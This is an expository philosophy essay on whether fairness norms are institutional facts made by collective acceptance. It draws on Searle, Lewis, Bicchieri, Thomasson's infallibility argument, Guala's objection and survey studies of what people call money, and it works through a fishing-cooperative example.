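# Fairness norms as conventions: when collective acceptance makes the fact

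## Facts that exist because people accept them

A fairness norm is a rule about who should get what, or who should carry which burden, that members of a group hold one another to. Equal shares and pay by seniority are examples. Some philosophers think that people can discover what is fair, and that it doesn't depend on what any particular group thinks. Others, in a line that goes back to David Hume in the eighteenth century, think that rules of property and justice exist in much the way money does, only because people follow them and expect one another to follow them. Social ontology is the branch of philosophy that studies how anything could exist in that way.

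### A mountain and a banknote

A mountain 4,000 metres high would be just as high if nobody had ever measured it, and if everyone believed it stood at 5,000 metres, everyone would be wrong. The weight of a twenty-dollar bill and the chemistry of its ink are facts of this kind, but its being money is not. As a rough test for the difference, the philosopher John Searle (2006) asks in *Social Ontology* whether the fact could have held if there had never been any conscious beings. The gravitational pull between the earth and the moon could have existed without them, but money, marriage and government could not. Searle calls facts of the first kind observer-independent and facts of the second kind observer-relative.

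Whether something is money is still not a matter of personal opinion. Someone who insists that a genuine banknote is not money is mistaken. Larue (2022), in *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics*, illustrates the point with metals. Prices depend on people just as much as taste does, but anyone can check them to see whether copper is cheaper than gold, whereas "gold is more beautiful than copper" is a judgement of taste. It is harder to say whether a whole group could be mistaken about its own money.

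Searle adds that the attitudes that make the bill money are themselves observer-independent. A shopkeeper either thinks the bill is money or does not, whatever other people suppose she thinks. So even where a rule exists only because of what people think, what each of them thinks is an ordinary psychological fact that the others can get wrong.

An institutional fact is one that holds only because a group accepts a rule that makes it so. To show how such facts arise, Searle imagines a community that builds a wall around its dwellings. At first the wall keeps people out because it is hard to climb. Over the years it crumbles to a line of stones that anyone could step across, but the line still keeps people out because they recognize its status as a boundary they are not supposed to cross. When a group assigns a status regularly, the assignment takes the form of a rule, "X counts as Y in context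 C". For example, a piece of paper of a certain pattern from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (X) counts as a twenty-dollar bill (Y) in the United States (C). Such a rule is called constitutive because its acceptance makes Ys possible. One status can also be the basis for another. Certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering that sentence counts as a promise, and the promise may count as entering a contract. Each status carries rights and duties, so if a field counts as mine, you have a reason to keep off it even when you would like to cross.

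Barry Smith pointed out in an exchange with Searle, *The Construction of Social Reality* (Smith and Searle 2003), that the formula often has nothing to put in the place of X. His example is a bank balance. The blip on the bank's disk is a record of the money, and nobody can buy anything with the blip itself. Searle replied that he had meant the formula as a "useful mnemonic", not a definition, and by 2006 he had granted that corporations and most money need no physical object. His more general version is "We accept (S has power (S does A))". He later restated his view in *Human Social Reality and Language*, where he drops even the need for a prior rule. For example, people who keep saying that they had better not decide anything until Sally arrives are already treating Sally as the boss.

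The general version suits norms of fairness better than the original formula does. In a cooperative of 100 fishers, the rule "share the catch equally" seems to be what Searle would call a regulative rule, one that governs an activity that would go on without it, since crews divide fish with or without a rule. But if the fishers accept the rule, each of them gains a claim to a hundredth of whatever the others land. Hindriks, in *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World*, argues that the contrast between regulative and constitutive rules is mainly one of wording, since a regulative rule spells out the rights and duties that a constitutive rule leaves implicit in a status. On that view, it hardly matters whether the sharing rule is called regulative or constitutive.

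Collective acceptance is a group's shared treatment of a rule or status as holding, and theories differ on what it requires of each member. Thomasson's *Social Entities* sets out the main rival accounts. For Searle, each member has an attitude of the form "we intend" or "we accept", which does not reduce to a set of "I intend" attitudes. Michael Bratman builds shared intentions out of individual ones that refer to each other. Margaret Gilbert assigns the intention to a plural subject, which people form by committing themselves jointly. Tuomela, in *Collective acceptance, social institutions, and social reality*, also requires that members be collectively committed to what they accept. Larue objects, with some justice, that Searle never makes clear how a group comes to recognise something in practice. A fishing cooperative whose members all pool their fish while privately thinking the rule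 foolish accepts the rule if going along is enough, but may not if acceptance requires commitment.

Not every social fact depends on people accepting it. Thomasson's example is a recession, which depends on many purchases and dismissals but can happen in a society that has no concept of a recession.

### Driving on the right

The philosopher David Lewis analyzed similar cases without any notion of status, using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. His 1969 book *Convention* starts from coordination problems. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road. If both keep right, or both keep left, each gets a payoff of 1; if they choose differently, each gets 0. Neither driver prefers one side to the other. Philosophers still start from this game, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) uses it to introduce Lewis.

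The entry *Convention* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes Lewis's definition in full. A regularity R in the behaviour of a population, in a situation that keeps recurring, is a convention if and only if the following holds in every instance, and everyone knows that it holds, knows that everyone knows it, and so on (Lewis calls this common knowledge):

1. All the members follow R.
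2. Each of them expects the rest to follow it.
3. They rank the possible combinations of what people might do in roughly the same order.
4. So long as no more than one person departs from R, each member wants all of them to follow it.
5. There is a rival regularity R′, which nobody could follow at the same time as R, and if no more than one person departed from R′, each member would want all of them to follow that instead.

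Driving on the right sustains itself without police enforcement, because a driver who moves to the left while others keep right risks a crash. The convention is arbitrary in the sense that she would want to keep left if the others did. Lewis later relaxed the definition of convention to allow occasional exceptions.

None of those five clauses mentions what anyone ought to do, which Gilbert thinks is a serious omission. She argues that a social circle might have a convention of sending a thank-you note after dinner even if few people still send one, and that those who don't are open to reproach. Lewis had foreseen the complaint and answered that conventions tend to become norms, because a person who breaks one acts against her own preferences and everyone else's, and others will hold it against her. Gilbert replies that a tendency is not enough, since people could in principle keep up a Lewis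 convention without ever regarding it as a norm. The dispute may not matter much for a theory of traffic, but it matters for a theory of fairness, because a rule of fairness that nobody thought anyone ought to follow would be strange.

The fishers also differ from the drivers in having opposed interests, a difference the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) describes with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two fishers decide separately whether to put their fish into a common pool. If both pool, each gets 3. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one pools, she gets nothing and the other gets 4. A fisher who cares only about her own fish does better by holding back, whatever her neighbour does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0). This is not a coordination problem, so equal sharing among such people is not a convention in Lewis's sense.

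But suppose that both fishers follow a norm of sharing as long as others do. Each now most prefers that both pool, then that neither does, then holding back while the other pools, and finally pooling alone. Each therefore does best by matching the other, as drivers do when choosing a side of the road. In Bicchieri's account, social norms turn conflicts of interest into coordination problems in this way, but only for people who expect enough others to go along.

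### What people think, and what they think others think

The word "expect" can cover several attitudes. A first-order belief is what a person privately thinks ought to be done. A second-order belief is what she thinks others think ought to be done. Her empirical expectation is what she expects others to do, usually from having watched them. Her normative expectation is a second-order belief that others think she ought to conform, sometimes with the expectation that they will punish her if she doesn't. A fisher could think equal sharing silly, believe that her neighbours think it right, have seen them pool their fish every evening for years, and be fairly sure that they would shun her if she kept hers.

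In Bicchieri's use, an expectation is normative only if the "ought" in it expresses an obligation. Someone who thinks that others ought to cut a cake into equal parts because that is fair thinks they have an obligation to do so. People ought to drive on the right in the sense that they will get hurt otherwise, and that kind of "ought" does not make an expectation normative.

People's own views about what they should do can differ from their second-order beliefs about what society expects of them, and the second-order beliefs often influence behaviour more. *Social Norms* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites a 1969 study in which Warner and DeFleur reported that discriminatory behaviour depended mainly on what people believed society expected of them, rather than on what they themselves thought they should do.

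A group is in a state of pluralistic ignorance when most of its members are wrong about what most members privately think. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, traces the term to a 1931 book by the psychologist Floyd Allport and his student Daniel Katz. Katz's survey of American college students found that most white fraternity members said privately that they had no objection to admitting racial minorities, yet consistently voted to keep them out. Most members favoured admission but believed they were in the minority. Miller stresses that only a group can be in this state, because one person's misreading of her peers is just a mistake. Bicchieri uses a narrower definition, on which each person wrongly believes that her private view differs from everyone else's, and all behave alike in public, against that view.

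The cooperative can now take four forms, which differ in how many of the 100 fishers privately accept equal sharing and in what everyone believes that number to be.

| Pattern | Fishers who privately accept equal sharing | Fishers who everyone thinks accept it | Pluralistic ignorance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | about 80 | no |
| B | 20 | 80 | yes |
| C | 80 | 20 | yes |
| D | 20 | 20 | no |

In B, each of the 80 people who do not accept the rule thinks she is in a small minority. The 20 who do accept it think, wrongly, that they are in the majority. In C, each of the 80 supporters of equal sharing thinks hardly anyone else agrees with her.

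This error is easy to confuse with the false consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how much others are like them. For Miller, pluralistic ignorance is a gap between the average guess and the truth, while false consensus is a correlation between a person's own view and their guess. Suppose that in B the 20 who accept the rule guess that 90 fishers do, and the other 80 guess 77.5. The average guess is still 80, which is 60 too many, so the pluralistic ignorance is as bad as before. But the people who accept the rule now guess higher than those who don't, so the cooperative also shows false consensus.

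The table leaves out what the fishers do. Suppose that each of them pools her fish whenever she thinks most of the others believe she ought to. Then everyone pools in A and B, and nobody does in C or D. A harbour master who watches the fish come in can't tell A from B, or C from D. The fishers in B can't tell from watching either, since each sees her neighbours pooling and may well attribute it to conviction. Bicchieri describes the same mistake among women who dislike wearing a veil but take other women's veils as evidence of religious devotion. A secret ballot would distinguish A from B.

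The norm in force is the rule a group actually holds its members to, and an outsider can describe it without endorsing it. Critical fairness is what is really fair. A fisher could appeal to it by saying that equal sharing, though everyone enforces it, cheats the crews who go out in winter.

Whether an observer can tell the norm in force from people's beliefs about it depends partly on which cooperatives the observer has seen. The observer might be an anthropologist or a learned model, meaning a system such as a neural network that picks up its concepts from examples. In cooperatives like A and D, the number of fishers who accept the rule always matches the number whom people think accept it, so an observer's examples can't show which number it has learned to track if it has seen only these. In B and C the two numbers differ. Whether B and C also separate the norm from beliefs about it depends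 on what a norm is, which is in dispute. If the norm is whatever most members privately accept, they do, because in both cases the members are wrong about their own norm. If the norm consists in what members expect of one another, the fishers in B have a norm of equal sharing and are right to think so, even though 80 of them wish they didn't have it.

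## When a whole group can be wrong about its own rules

One person can be wrong about whether a banknote is money, but it is less clear whether everyone who uses the money could be wrong at once. Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, argues that a group must be right about some features of its own institutions. If norms of fairness are institutional facts, her argument applies to them too, and the hundred fishers of the cooperative can't be mistaken about some part of their own norm, though how large a part depends on the details of the argument.

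### What everyone could get wrong about gold

Philosophers use "kind" for a class of things that belong together, such as gold, tigers or banknotes. Thomasson says a kind has natural boundaries if two principles are true of it. The Ignorance Principle is that the conditions that determine what belongs to the kind could all remain unknown to everyone. The Error Principle is that whatever people believe about the kind's nature could turn out to be massively wrong.

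A whole community can be ignorant or mistaken about what gold is. For most of history nobody knew that gold is the element with atomic number 79, and people might never have found out. Chemists could also discover that they are wrong about this. This "could" concerns what people might learn, given what they know now. But if gold does have atomic number 79, nothing without that number could have been gold, and chemists' belief isn't what makes this true.

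Something can depend on minds and still have natural boundaries in this sense. Pain, for example, depends on minds, but what makes a state a pain may be the role it plays in causing behaviour, and everyone could be ignorant of that role or wrong about it. So if people have some protection from error about money, that can't be just because money depends on minds. Thomasson thinks it is because money depends on people accepting something about money in particular.

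### Why the accepted conditions can't be mistaken

Her Dependence Principle states what has to be accepted. Let K be an institutional kind, such as being a twenty-dollar bill. Then, necessarily, an object x is K if and only if there is a set of conditions C such that

- the group collectively accepts that anything that meets C is K, and
- x meets C.

For a twenty-dollar bill, C might be having a certain pattern and coming from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing. Could Americans accept these conditions as sufficient, and then discover that some bills that met them had never been twenty-dollar bills? Thomasson's answer is no, and it follows from the principle:

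1. Suppose that the group accepts that anything that meets C is K.
2. Take any object x that meets C.
3. There is then a set of conditions that the group accepts as sufficient and that x meets, namely C.
4. So, by the Dependence Principle, x is K.
5. Since x could have been any object that meets C, everything that meets C is K.

If a group accepts certain conditions as sufficient for belonging to an institutional kind, those conditions are sufficient, so the Error Principle is false of institutional kinds. When chemists accept that gold has atomic number 79, they are trying to describe something that already existed, whereas when a group accepts that certain bills are money, it is deciding what counts as money.

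The Ignorance Principle also fails, as long as at least one thing of the kind exists. If some object is a twenty-dollar bill, the Dependence Principle implies that the group accepts some set of conditions that the object meets, and by steps 1 to 5 those conditions are sufficient. So the group has at least one true belief about what makes something a twenty-dollar bill. Gold, by contrast, existed long before anyone had any beliefs about it.

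Thomasson gives a parallel principle for laws and corporations, which are not physical objects. A law exists when the group accepts that certain events, such as a show of hands in a legislature, are enough for a law to exist, and those events take place. The same proof applies. A norm of fairness seems more like a law, and a fair share under that norm more like a banknote.

Suppose the fishers accept that any share of one hundredth of the day's catch is fair. Then any such share is fair by their norm, and they can't later discover that the norm had required something else all along. But a fisher who complains that equal sharing cheats the winter crews is talking about critical fairness rather than fairness by the group's norm. The proof has no bearing on her complaint unless critical fairness is itself an institutional kind.

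### How much the proof leaves open

Thomasson warns against making too much of this result, which protects only the conditions that a group accepts as sufficient. Suppose the fishers also believe that no share is fair unless the oldest fisher has handed it out. One evening he is ill, and they divide the catch equally without him. If one hundredth of the catch is enough for a share to be fair by their norm, then these shares are fair, and the belief that the oldest fisher has to hand them out is false. The fishers could reply that they never accepted equal weight as enough on its own. But then the condition they accept as sufficient is equal weight plus distribution by the oldest fisher, and they were wrong to describe it as equal weight alone.

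The proof also rules out only total ignorance. A group must have some true belief about what makes something K, but it needn't know everything relevant, and it may not know the Dependence Principle. Thomasson borrows Searle's example of people who think God established their king, when in fact he is king because they accept him. Similarly, the fishers might think of equal sharing as an ancient law of the sea that their grandparents discovered.

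If people accept that whoever God chose is king, and God chose nobody, then nobody meets the condition. By the Dependence Principle there is no king, however many people bow to the man on the throne. Thomasson's description of the king is right only if people accept a condition that he does meet, such as being the old king's eldest son, and also believe that God laid that condition down. The same distinction matters for fairness, because people who accept equal sharing often do so because they think it is really fair. If the condition they accept is "one hundredth of the catch", the proof applies. If it is "whatever is really fair, which we take to be one hundredth of the catch", the fishers could be wrong about what meets their condition, just as people who accept whoever God chose as king could be wrong about who meets theirs.

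A single member can be ignorant of the group's rules, because the limited protection against error applies only to the group as a whole. Thomasson leaves open exactly how a group's acceptance relates to what its members accept, but she thinks most of them must accept the relevant principles, at least in their role as members. The protection also covers only the group's present rules. Cowry shells are money in a society only while people there accept them, and people today can be wrong about whether their ancestors used them as money.

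Outsiders have no protection against being wrong about a group's rules. Other societies can be wrong about everything that makes something money in ours, and have to investigate it as chemists investigate gold. An anthropologist studying how the fishers divide their catch is in the same position, as is a learned model that has only seen records of what the fishers do.

### Faulty scales

The proof is about conditions, and people can agree on the conditions but still be wrong about which things meet them. The philosopher Brian Epstein distinguishes grounds from anchors, and Francesco Guala's *Epstein on Anchors and Grounds* explains the distinction with a banknote called Billy. Billy is money because the Bureau of Engraving and Printing issued it, and that fact is the ground. If Searle is right, being issued by the Bureau makes a piece of paper money because people in the United States accept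 a constitutive rule to that effect, and their acceptance anchors the rule. Given the rule, Billy is money because of where it came from, whatever anybody thinks about it.

In the cooperative, the fishers' acceptance anchors the rule of equal sharing, and the weight of a basket grounds its being a fair share by that rule. Suppose they land 1,000 kg one evening, so each of the 100 fishers should get 10 kg. They use two sets of scales, one that shows 10 kg for a 9 kg basket and one that shows 10 kg for an 11 kg basket. Fifty fishers use each set, so the shares add up to the whole catch (450 kg plus 550 kg) and nobody suspects an error. All 100 fishers wrongly believe that the split was equal. By their own rule, half of them are owed another kilogram.

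This is a case-level error, a mistake about whether a particular case satisfies the rule in force. A group makes the same kind of error when everyone takes a counterfeit for a real twenty-dollar bill. The counterfeit may pass through hundreds of hands without anyone doubting it, but it was never money because it didn't come from the Bureau. The mistake can also go the other way. Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, repeats an example of Searle's in which a ten-dollar bill drops from the printing press straight into a crack in the floorboards. Nobody ever thinks about that bill, but it is still a ten-dollar bill.

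It can be hard to tell a mistake about a particular case from a change in the rule. If people accept counterfeits for long enough, perhaps their rule has become that anything that looks right is money. One test is what people do when they learn the truth. If the fishers with 11 kg hand over a kilogram when they learn that the scales were wrong, their rule was about weight, and they had been mistaken in thinking that evening's division followed it. If they all say that a share is whatever the scales read, and would have said so before, then the division was fair by their rule. The test isn't perfect, since people sometimes change a rule when they find out what they would lose by following it.

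A rule-level error is a mistake about which rule is in force, such as a newcomer's belief that the oldest fishers get more. A whole group could also make one, consistently with Thomasson's proof. Suppose the members of a fishing cooperative would all say that they share equally, but in practice skippers take a double share. Nobody objects, and when a crew once tried to give its skipper a single share, the other crews told them off. Thomasson notes that her argument doesn't require people to have principles consciously in mind, since acceptance could consist in a practice of treating some things as members of a kind and rejecting others. On that reading, the rule these fishers accept is that skippers get double. Any share that follows this rule is fair by their norm, so the proof holds, yet every fisher is wrong about what the norm is. The proof shows that accepted conditions are sufficient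 without showing that people can tell which conditions they accept.

If acceptance means explicit belief instead, the fishers accept equal sharing and break their own rule every evening. Whether pluralistic ignorance counts as an error about the rule also depends on what acceptance is. Epstein discusses several theories of what anchors a rule. For Hume, it is a practice together with people's belief that the practice benefits them all. For the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, it is regular conformity, shared standards of behaviour, and criticism of people who fall short. Hart's theory would favour the double share, since the fishers criticise people for giving a skipper too little.

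There are also cases that nobody can settle, even with good scales and a clear view of what everyone does. Say the rule is that everyone who fished that day gets an equal share. One fisher went out at dawn, felt ill, and was back after twenty minutes. The others know exactly what she did, so more evidence won't settle whether she fished that day. *Are Social Kinds Vague and Does It Matter?* (2026) traces the neglect of vagueness in social ontology to a widespread assumption that collective attitudes fix what belongs to a social kind, and that membership is therefore transparent to the people concerned. The example suggests that the second part doesn't follow from the first. People can make a vague rule, and making it doesn't tell them how it applies in every case. This is compatible with Thomasson's proof, which guarantees a fair share to anyone who clearly meets the accepted condition but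 doesn't settle the case of the fisher who came back early.

Thomasson discusses a related difficulty, which she takes from Hart. A contract that somebody signs under duress may not bind him, and whether something is a contract also depends on precedent, so it seems impossible to list the sufficient conditions for being a contract. She replies that people may accept that something is a contract if judges who followed certain rules would regard it as one. Many norms of fairness might work like this. Fishers who agree on equal shares may also agree on exceptions for illness, broken boats and funerals, and let somebody judge which other cases are similar enough. Vagueness can also be a problem for realists. Franda, in *Social Kinds, Social Objects, and Vague Boundaries*, argues against the view that social categories have natural boundaries independent of our thought.

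### Recessions, money and prime ministers

How much a group can get wrong also depends on the type of social kind. Khalidi sorts social kinds by whether people must have attitudes towards the kind for it to exist, and whether they must also have attitudes towards each instance of it.

| Examples | Must people have attitudes towards the kind? | Must they recognise each instance? |
|---|---|---|
| recession, racism | no | no |
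| money, war | yes | no |
| permanent resident, prime minister | yes | yes |

A society can be racist even if nobody in it has the concept of racism, and the racists may sincerely deny that they are prejudiced. Money can't exist unless somebody has thoughts about money, but a particular bill can be money without anyone thinking about it, such as one lying unnoticed under the floorboards. A person can be prime minister only if certain people regard her as prime minister.

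Khalidi puts war in the same group as money, and he disagrees with Searle about it. Searle imagined a cocktail party for everyone in Paris that gets out of hand and kills more people than the Battle of Austerlitz. He said it still isn't a war because part of being a war is that people think it is one. Khalidi answers that a border skirmish could escalate and drag on until historians rightly called it a war, though neither side had thought of it that way. And if everyone in Paris agreed that the event was only a party, they might all be wrong, since it could have been a street fight. Khalidi thinks whether something is a war depends partly on its causal properties, such as how many troops fight and for how long.

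For kinds like permanent resident there is much less room for error. An official may turn down an applicant in the mistaken belief that she has a criminal record, but Khalidi thinks the decision usually still settles whether she is a permanent resident.

If the fishers' rule is equal shares by weight, a fair share is like a banknote. The fishers need some idea of what people are owed, but a given basket can be a fair share without anyone thinking so, and faulty scales can fool everybody. Some groups instead have a rule that a division is fair if the elders approve it, or if everyone concerned has agreed to it. A fair share is then more like permanent residence, because the approval or agreement makes it fair. If the elders approve a division because they misheard how big the catch was, it is still fair by that rule. So how far a group can be wrong about particular cases depends on the content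 of its norm, not only on its being a norm.

The category "norm of fairness" itself looks more like racism or recession, which can exist before anyone has a concept of them. A village might divide its fish equally and shun anyone who hid some, though nobody there had the idea of a social norm. An anthropologist could then tell the villagers something new about themselves. *Kinds Before Their Concepts* (2026) calls social kinds opaque when they don't depend on attitudes directed at them, and asks how historians can explain the emergence of such kinds before people recognise them. The villagers must think there is something wrong with hiding fish, though, or there would be no norm for the anthropologist to find.

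Rules also have consequences that people don't write into them. In Khalidi's example, if the law requires applicants for permanent residence to have no criminal record, nobody will be surprised that new permanent residents don't have one, but it would be a discovery that most of them live in cities. Equal sharing could have such consequences too. Suppose a winter crew spends twelve hours at sea for every six that a summer crew spends, and all shares are the same. The winter crew gets half as much fish per hour. If nobody keeps track of hours, nobody may notice, and the fishers' acceptance of the rule won't help them find out. *Understanding Institutions without Collective Acceptance?* (Mäkelä, Hakli and Amadae 2018) quotes Thomasson making the same point with Marxist and feminist claims that practices involving money and the division of labour can oppress people without anyone intending or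 noticing it.

### Guala's objection

All of this assumes that the Dependence Principle is true, which Guala denies. In *Infallibilism and Human Kinds* (2010), he defines "infallibilism" as the claim that we can't possibly be wrong about some features of institutions, and argues that it fails for money, the standard example. In his view, money is whatever works as a means of paying, saving and reckoning prices.

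Thomasson's and Guala's views give different answers when people accept something as money but don't use it as money. Suppose a government issues a new note and everyone agrees that it counts as money, but shopkeepers expect it to lose its value, so they refuse it and trade in cigarettes. By Thomasson's principle the notes are money, because they meet conditions that people accept as sufficient. By Guala's account the cigarettes are money and the notes aren't, whatever people say. Vooys and Dick point out in *Money and Mental Contents* that this is an objection to the idea that acceptance is enough to make an institution, which Searle never claimed. But Thomasson's proof needs that idea, because step 4 goes from acceptance to fact. If acceptance were only one requirement among several, a group could be wrong about which conditions are sufficient for being money.

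Guala thinks people focus on conditions like being issued by the central bank because they help shopkeepers decide quickly whether to take a piece of paper. The paper is money because people take it in payment and expect others to do the same. He thinks philosophers who define money by such conditions have mistaken a signal for the thing it signals.

His comments on Epstein contain a distinction that might allow both sides to be partly right. A bill is a dollar because it comes from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, but that can't be what makes something money in general, since euros are money too. So perhaps Americans can't be wrong about what they accept as sufficient for being a dollar, but could be quite wrong about what money is. Similarly, the fishers might be unable to be wrong about what counts as a full share in their cooperative, but still have a poor theory of what makes any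 rule a norm of fairness.

Guala also has a more general argument, which Mäkelä and colleagues reconstruct. Science can study only real kinds, and the nature of a real kind doesn't depend on how we represent it. According to acceptance theories, the nature of institutions does depend on how we represent them, so science couldn't study them. But economists plainly do study money, so acceptance theories must be wrong.

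Mäkelä and colleagues offer several replies. One is that people collectively accept something as money for them, in their own society. They may have only a crude idea of money in general, perhaps that one can buy things with it, and economists can still discover what money is. Another reply concerns kinds of people, such as the philosopher Ian Hacking's interactive kinds, whose members change their behaviour because of how others classify them. Guala regards these as real kinds. Mäkelä and colleagues argue that these kinds depend on representations in just the sense he objects to, so he can't exclude institutions on that ground.

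Their simplest reply is that only the group's members would be infallible, not the scientists who study them. The fishers may be unable to be wrong about what they have accepted, but an economist who visits the harbour can be wrong about all of it, so she has to test her ideas against what she sees.

Perhaps the fishers can't be wrong about what they have accepted, but a visiting economist can be wrong about all of it and has to test her ideas against what she sees.

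Vooys and Dick object to the other half of Guala's view, that function is enough to make something money, whatever people think. Someone can take a five-dollar bill because she expects to spend it or because she wants a bookmark. The bill changes hands either way, but she takes it as money only in the first case. Vooys and Dick conclude that any account of money must include people's reasons for taking it, though these needn't be the collective attitudes Searle has in mind.

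The same objection applies to fairness. Two cooperatives might divide their fish equally every evening, one because its members think they owe it to each other and the other because an armed gang insists on it. Someone who measured only the shares would find no difference, but it would be odd to say that both had a norm of fairness. So even if Guala is right that acceptance alone doesn't make a norm, it doesn't follow that behaviour alone does.

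### What people call money

In *Money on My Mind*, Guala, Noyes and Keil (2025) asked ordinary people to classify things as money or not. They ran four studies, recruiting people in groups of about 200 through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks.

In Study 1, 195 people read about "post-America", a society that had collapsed after a viral outbreak and now traded in cigarettes or in shells. They rated statements from 1 (totally disagree) to 6 (totally agree). For "This is money", the cigarettes or shells in use averaged 4.48, and those not in use averaged 1.62. The old dollar bills averaged 3.75, but few people were undecided about them: 37% gave them a 6 and 28% gave them a 1. For "This counts as money in post-America", the dollar bills averaged only 1.57. So many people thought that the bills didn't count as money there but were still money. Thomasson's principle rules out that combination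 if the relevant group is post-America.

People might have said this only because they were used to dollars. Study 2 tested this by telling 206 people about an invented island whose inhabitants had traded in X-shaped metal objects called "kayan" and then switched to shells. The results were similar, with 4.32 for the shells and 3.68 for the abandoned objects. Across the two studies, roughly 40% of people considered only an object's current status, 25% only its makers' intentions, and 30% both.

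Study 4 examined the reasons behind these judgments. One group of 195 people listed properties of money, and two other groups (195 and 188 people) rated the 20 most common. Most people attributed the social properties, such as being a medium of exchange, to the community's current rules and practices (68%, against 25% for the creators' decisions). They attributed the physical properties, such as being green or made of paper, to the creators (76% against 17%). They also considered the social properties more central to money.

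Study 3 bears most directly on the dispute between Guala and Thomasson, because it separated recognition from function. Each of 198 people judged eight objects, which covered every combination of three features: whether people had originally made the object as a means of payment, whether people now used it in trade, and whether local norms and the government stipulated that it was a means of payment. One of the objects was a 500-dollar bill with a portrait of William McKinley, which people used in the 1930s and which now sits in museums. People answered the question "Are these objects money?" on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 6 (definitely yes), so the midpoint was 3.5. These are the averages for objects with one or two of the features:

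| Made as money | Used in trade | Recognised | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | 3.07 |
| no | yes | no | 3.17 |
| no | no | yes | 3.86 |
| yes | yes | no | 4.17 |
| yes | no | yes | 5.09 |
| no | yes | yes | 5.15 |

Recognition had the largest effect, raising ratings by about 2 points, compared with 1.2 for use and 1.1 for original purpose. It was also the only feature that brought an object above the midpoint by itself, though only slightly. No feature was necessary, since objects that people had made as money and still used were rated 4.17 without recognition.

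The averages combine two groups that Guala and colleagues found. About 42% of people thought that use in trade was enough to make something money, and 58% did not. Guala's own theory of money matches the minority view on this point.

These answers don't show that Guala's theory is false, because the two theories differ on how much such answers matter. If acceptance makes the fact, what people count as money is evidence about what money is, and perhaps the best evidence there is. If function makes the fact, people can be wrong about money, just as they were once wrong to think that whales were fish. The design of Study 3 also limits what it can show about acceptance. It counted an object as "recognised" if norms and the government stipulated that it was a means of payment, and its descriptions left out what anyone privately thought of those rules. A person could give the McKinley bill a low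 rating without having any view about whether a rule that everyone follows, but most people privately reject, is still the rule.

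## What a group must think for a norm to exist

Philosophers disagree about what people in a group must think for a norm to exist. They therefore disagree about whether a rule is a group's norm when everyone follows it but most of them privately think it is foolish. The disagreement hardly matters in pattern A of the fishing cooperative, where 80 of the 100 fishers accept equal sharing and everyone believes that about 80 do. It matters in pattern B, where 20 accept it but everyone believes that 80 do, and in pattern C, where 80 accept it but everyone believes that 20 do.

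### Expectations and conditional preferences

Cristina Bicchieri has revised her definition of a social norm several times, and Guala (2017), in *Review of Cristina Bicchieri’s Norms in the wild*, sets out the main versions. In the version from her 2006 book, a rule R is a social norm in a population, for situations of type S, if a large enough part of the population consists of people each of whom

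1. knows that R exists and applies to S, and
2. prefers to conform to R in S on condition that she believes both that enough people conform to it and that enough people expect her to.

These beliefs are the person's empirical and normative expectations. In a stronger version, the person also believes that the others want her to conform and may punish her if she doesn't. Bicchieri's 1993 definition contained no "ought". In 2006 she allowed that "expect" might mean that others think one has an obligation, and in 2017 she added this to the definition. Guala points out that she leaves the "ought" unexplained, but he doesn't think this makes her account circular, because it explains a group's norm by what individuals believe about obligations.

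The preference has to be conditional. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, points out that "I didn't pay my dues because nobody pays" is a reasonable excuse, but a soldier can't excuse murdering prisoners by saying that his comrades did it too. She takes paying dues to be a matter of social norms and not murdering to be a matter of moral norms, which people regard as binding whatever others do. A fisher who would pool her catch even if all her neighbours kept theirs isn't following a social norm in this sense. Gaus (2014), in the book review *Explaining Norms*, mentions a suggestion by the philosopher Shaun Nichols that equal division might be a personal norm, one that people hold to unconditionally. If all 80 supporters in pattern A held to it unconditionally, there would probably be no social norm of sharing in Bicchieri's sense, even though everyone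 shared and most people approved.

The 2006 definition requires people to prefer conforming if they have the two expectations, but it doesn't require them to have the expectations. So a norm can exist without anyone following it, as Merdes (2017) observes in *Growing Unpopular Norms*. Suppose every fisher prefers to pool her fish if she has both expectations. By the 2006 definition, the cooperative then has a norm of equal sharing in all four patterns, though the fishers follow it only in A and B, where they have the expectations.

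In her 2014 chapter, though, Bicchieri writes that empirical expectations, normative expectations and conditional preferences together define a social norm. She asks the reader to imagine being the last person alive. A broken chair would still exist, but the norms of the reader's old groups would not, because nobody would have the beliefs that supported them. If the expectations are part of the norm, the cooperative has a norm in A and B but not in C or D. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a large group of thieves moves into an honest community. People stop expecting honesty and see no reason to be honest themselves, and the norm probably ceases to exist. By the 2006 definition, it would survive as long as people would still prefer to be honest if they could expect honesty from others.

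### What people themselves think one ought to do

Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood proposed a definition that refers to people's own views. In their 2013 book, the one Gaus reviews, a principle P is a norm in a group if and only if

1. a significant proportion of the members have normative attitudes that correspond to P, and
2. a significant proportion of the members know that a significant proportion have such attitudes.

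Henderson (2014), in *Book Review*, lists as normative attitudes: beliefs and judgements about what one ought to do, normative expectations, reactive attitudes such as disapproval, and dispositions to have any of these. "Normative expectation" here means thinking that people owe one something, whereas in Bicchieri's work it means believing that others think so. Merely wanting people to follow the rule doesn't count as a normative attitude.

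Brennan and colleagues argue for their definition partly by describing groups that other theories seem to misjudge. Some friends regularly have lunch at the same inn. They hate rules, would enjoy the lunches less if they thought anyone felt obliged to come, and don't criticise anyone who stays away. Brennan and colleagues say these friends have a shared practice but no norm. Most of the imaginary Moldovans think people shouldn't urinate in public swimming pools, and they disapprove of anyone who does. Most of them do it anyway, hide it, feel guilty, and wrongly suppose that everyone else complies. Brennan and colleagues conclude that the Moldovans have a norm against urinating in pools but no practice of refraining.

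If a significant proportion means a majority, only pattern A contains a norm on this account. In B, most fishers lack the attitude. In C, most have it, but nobody knows that most do. D meets neither condition.

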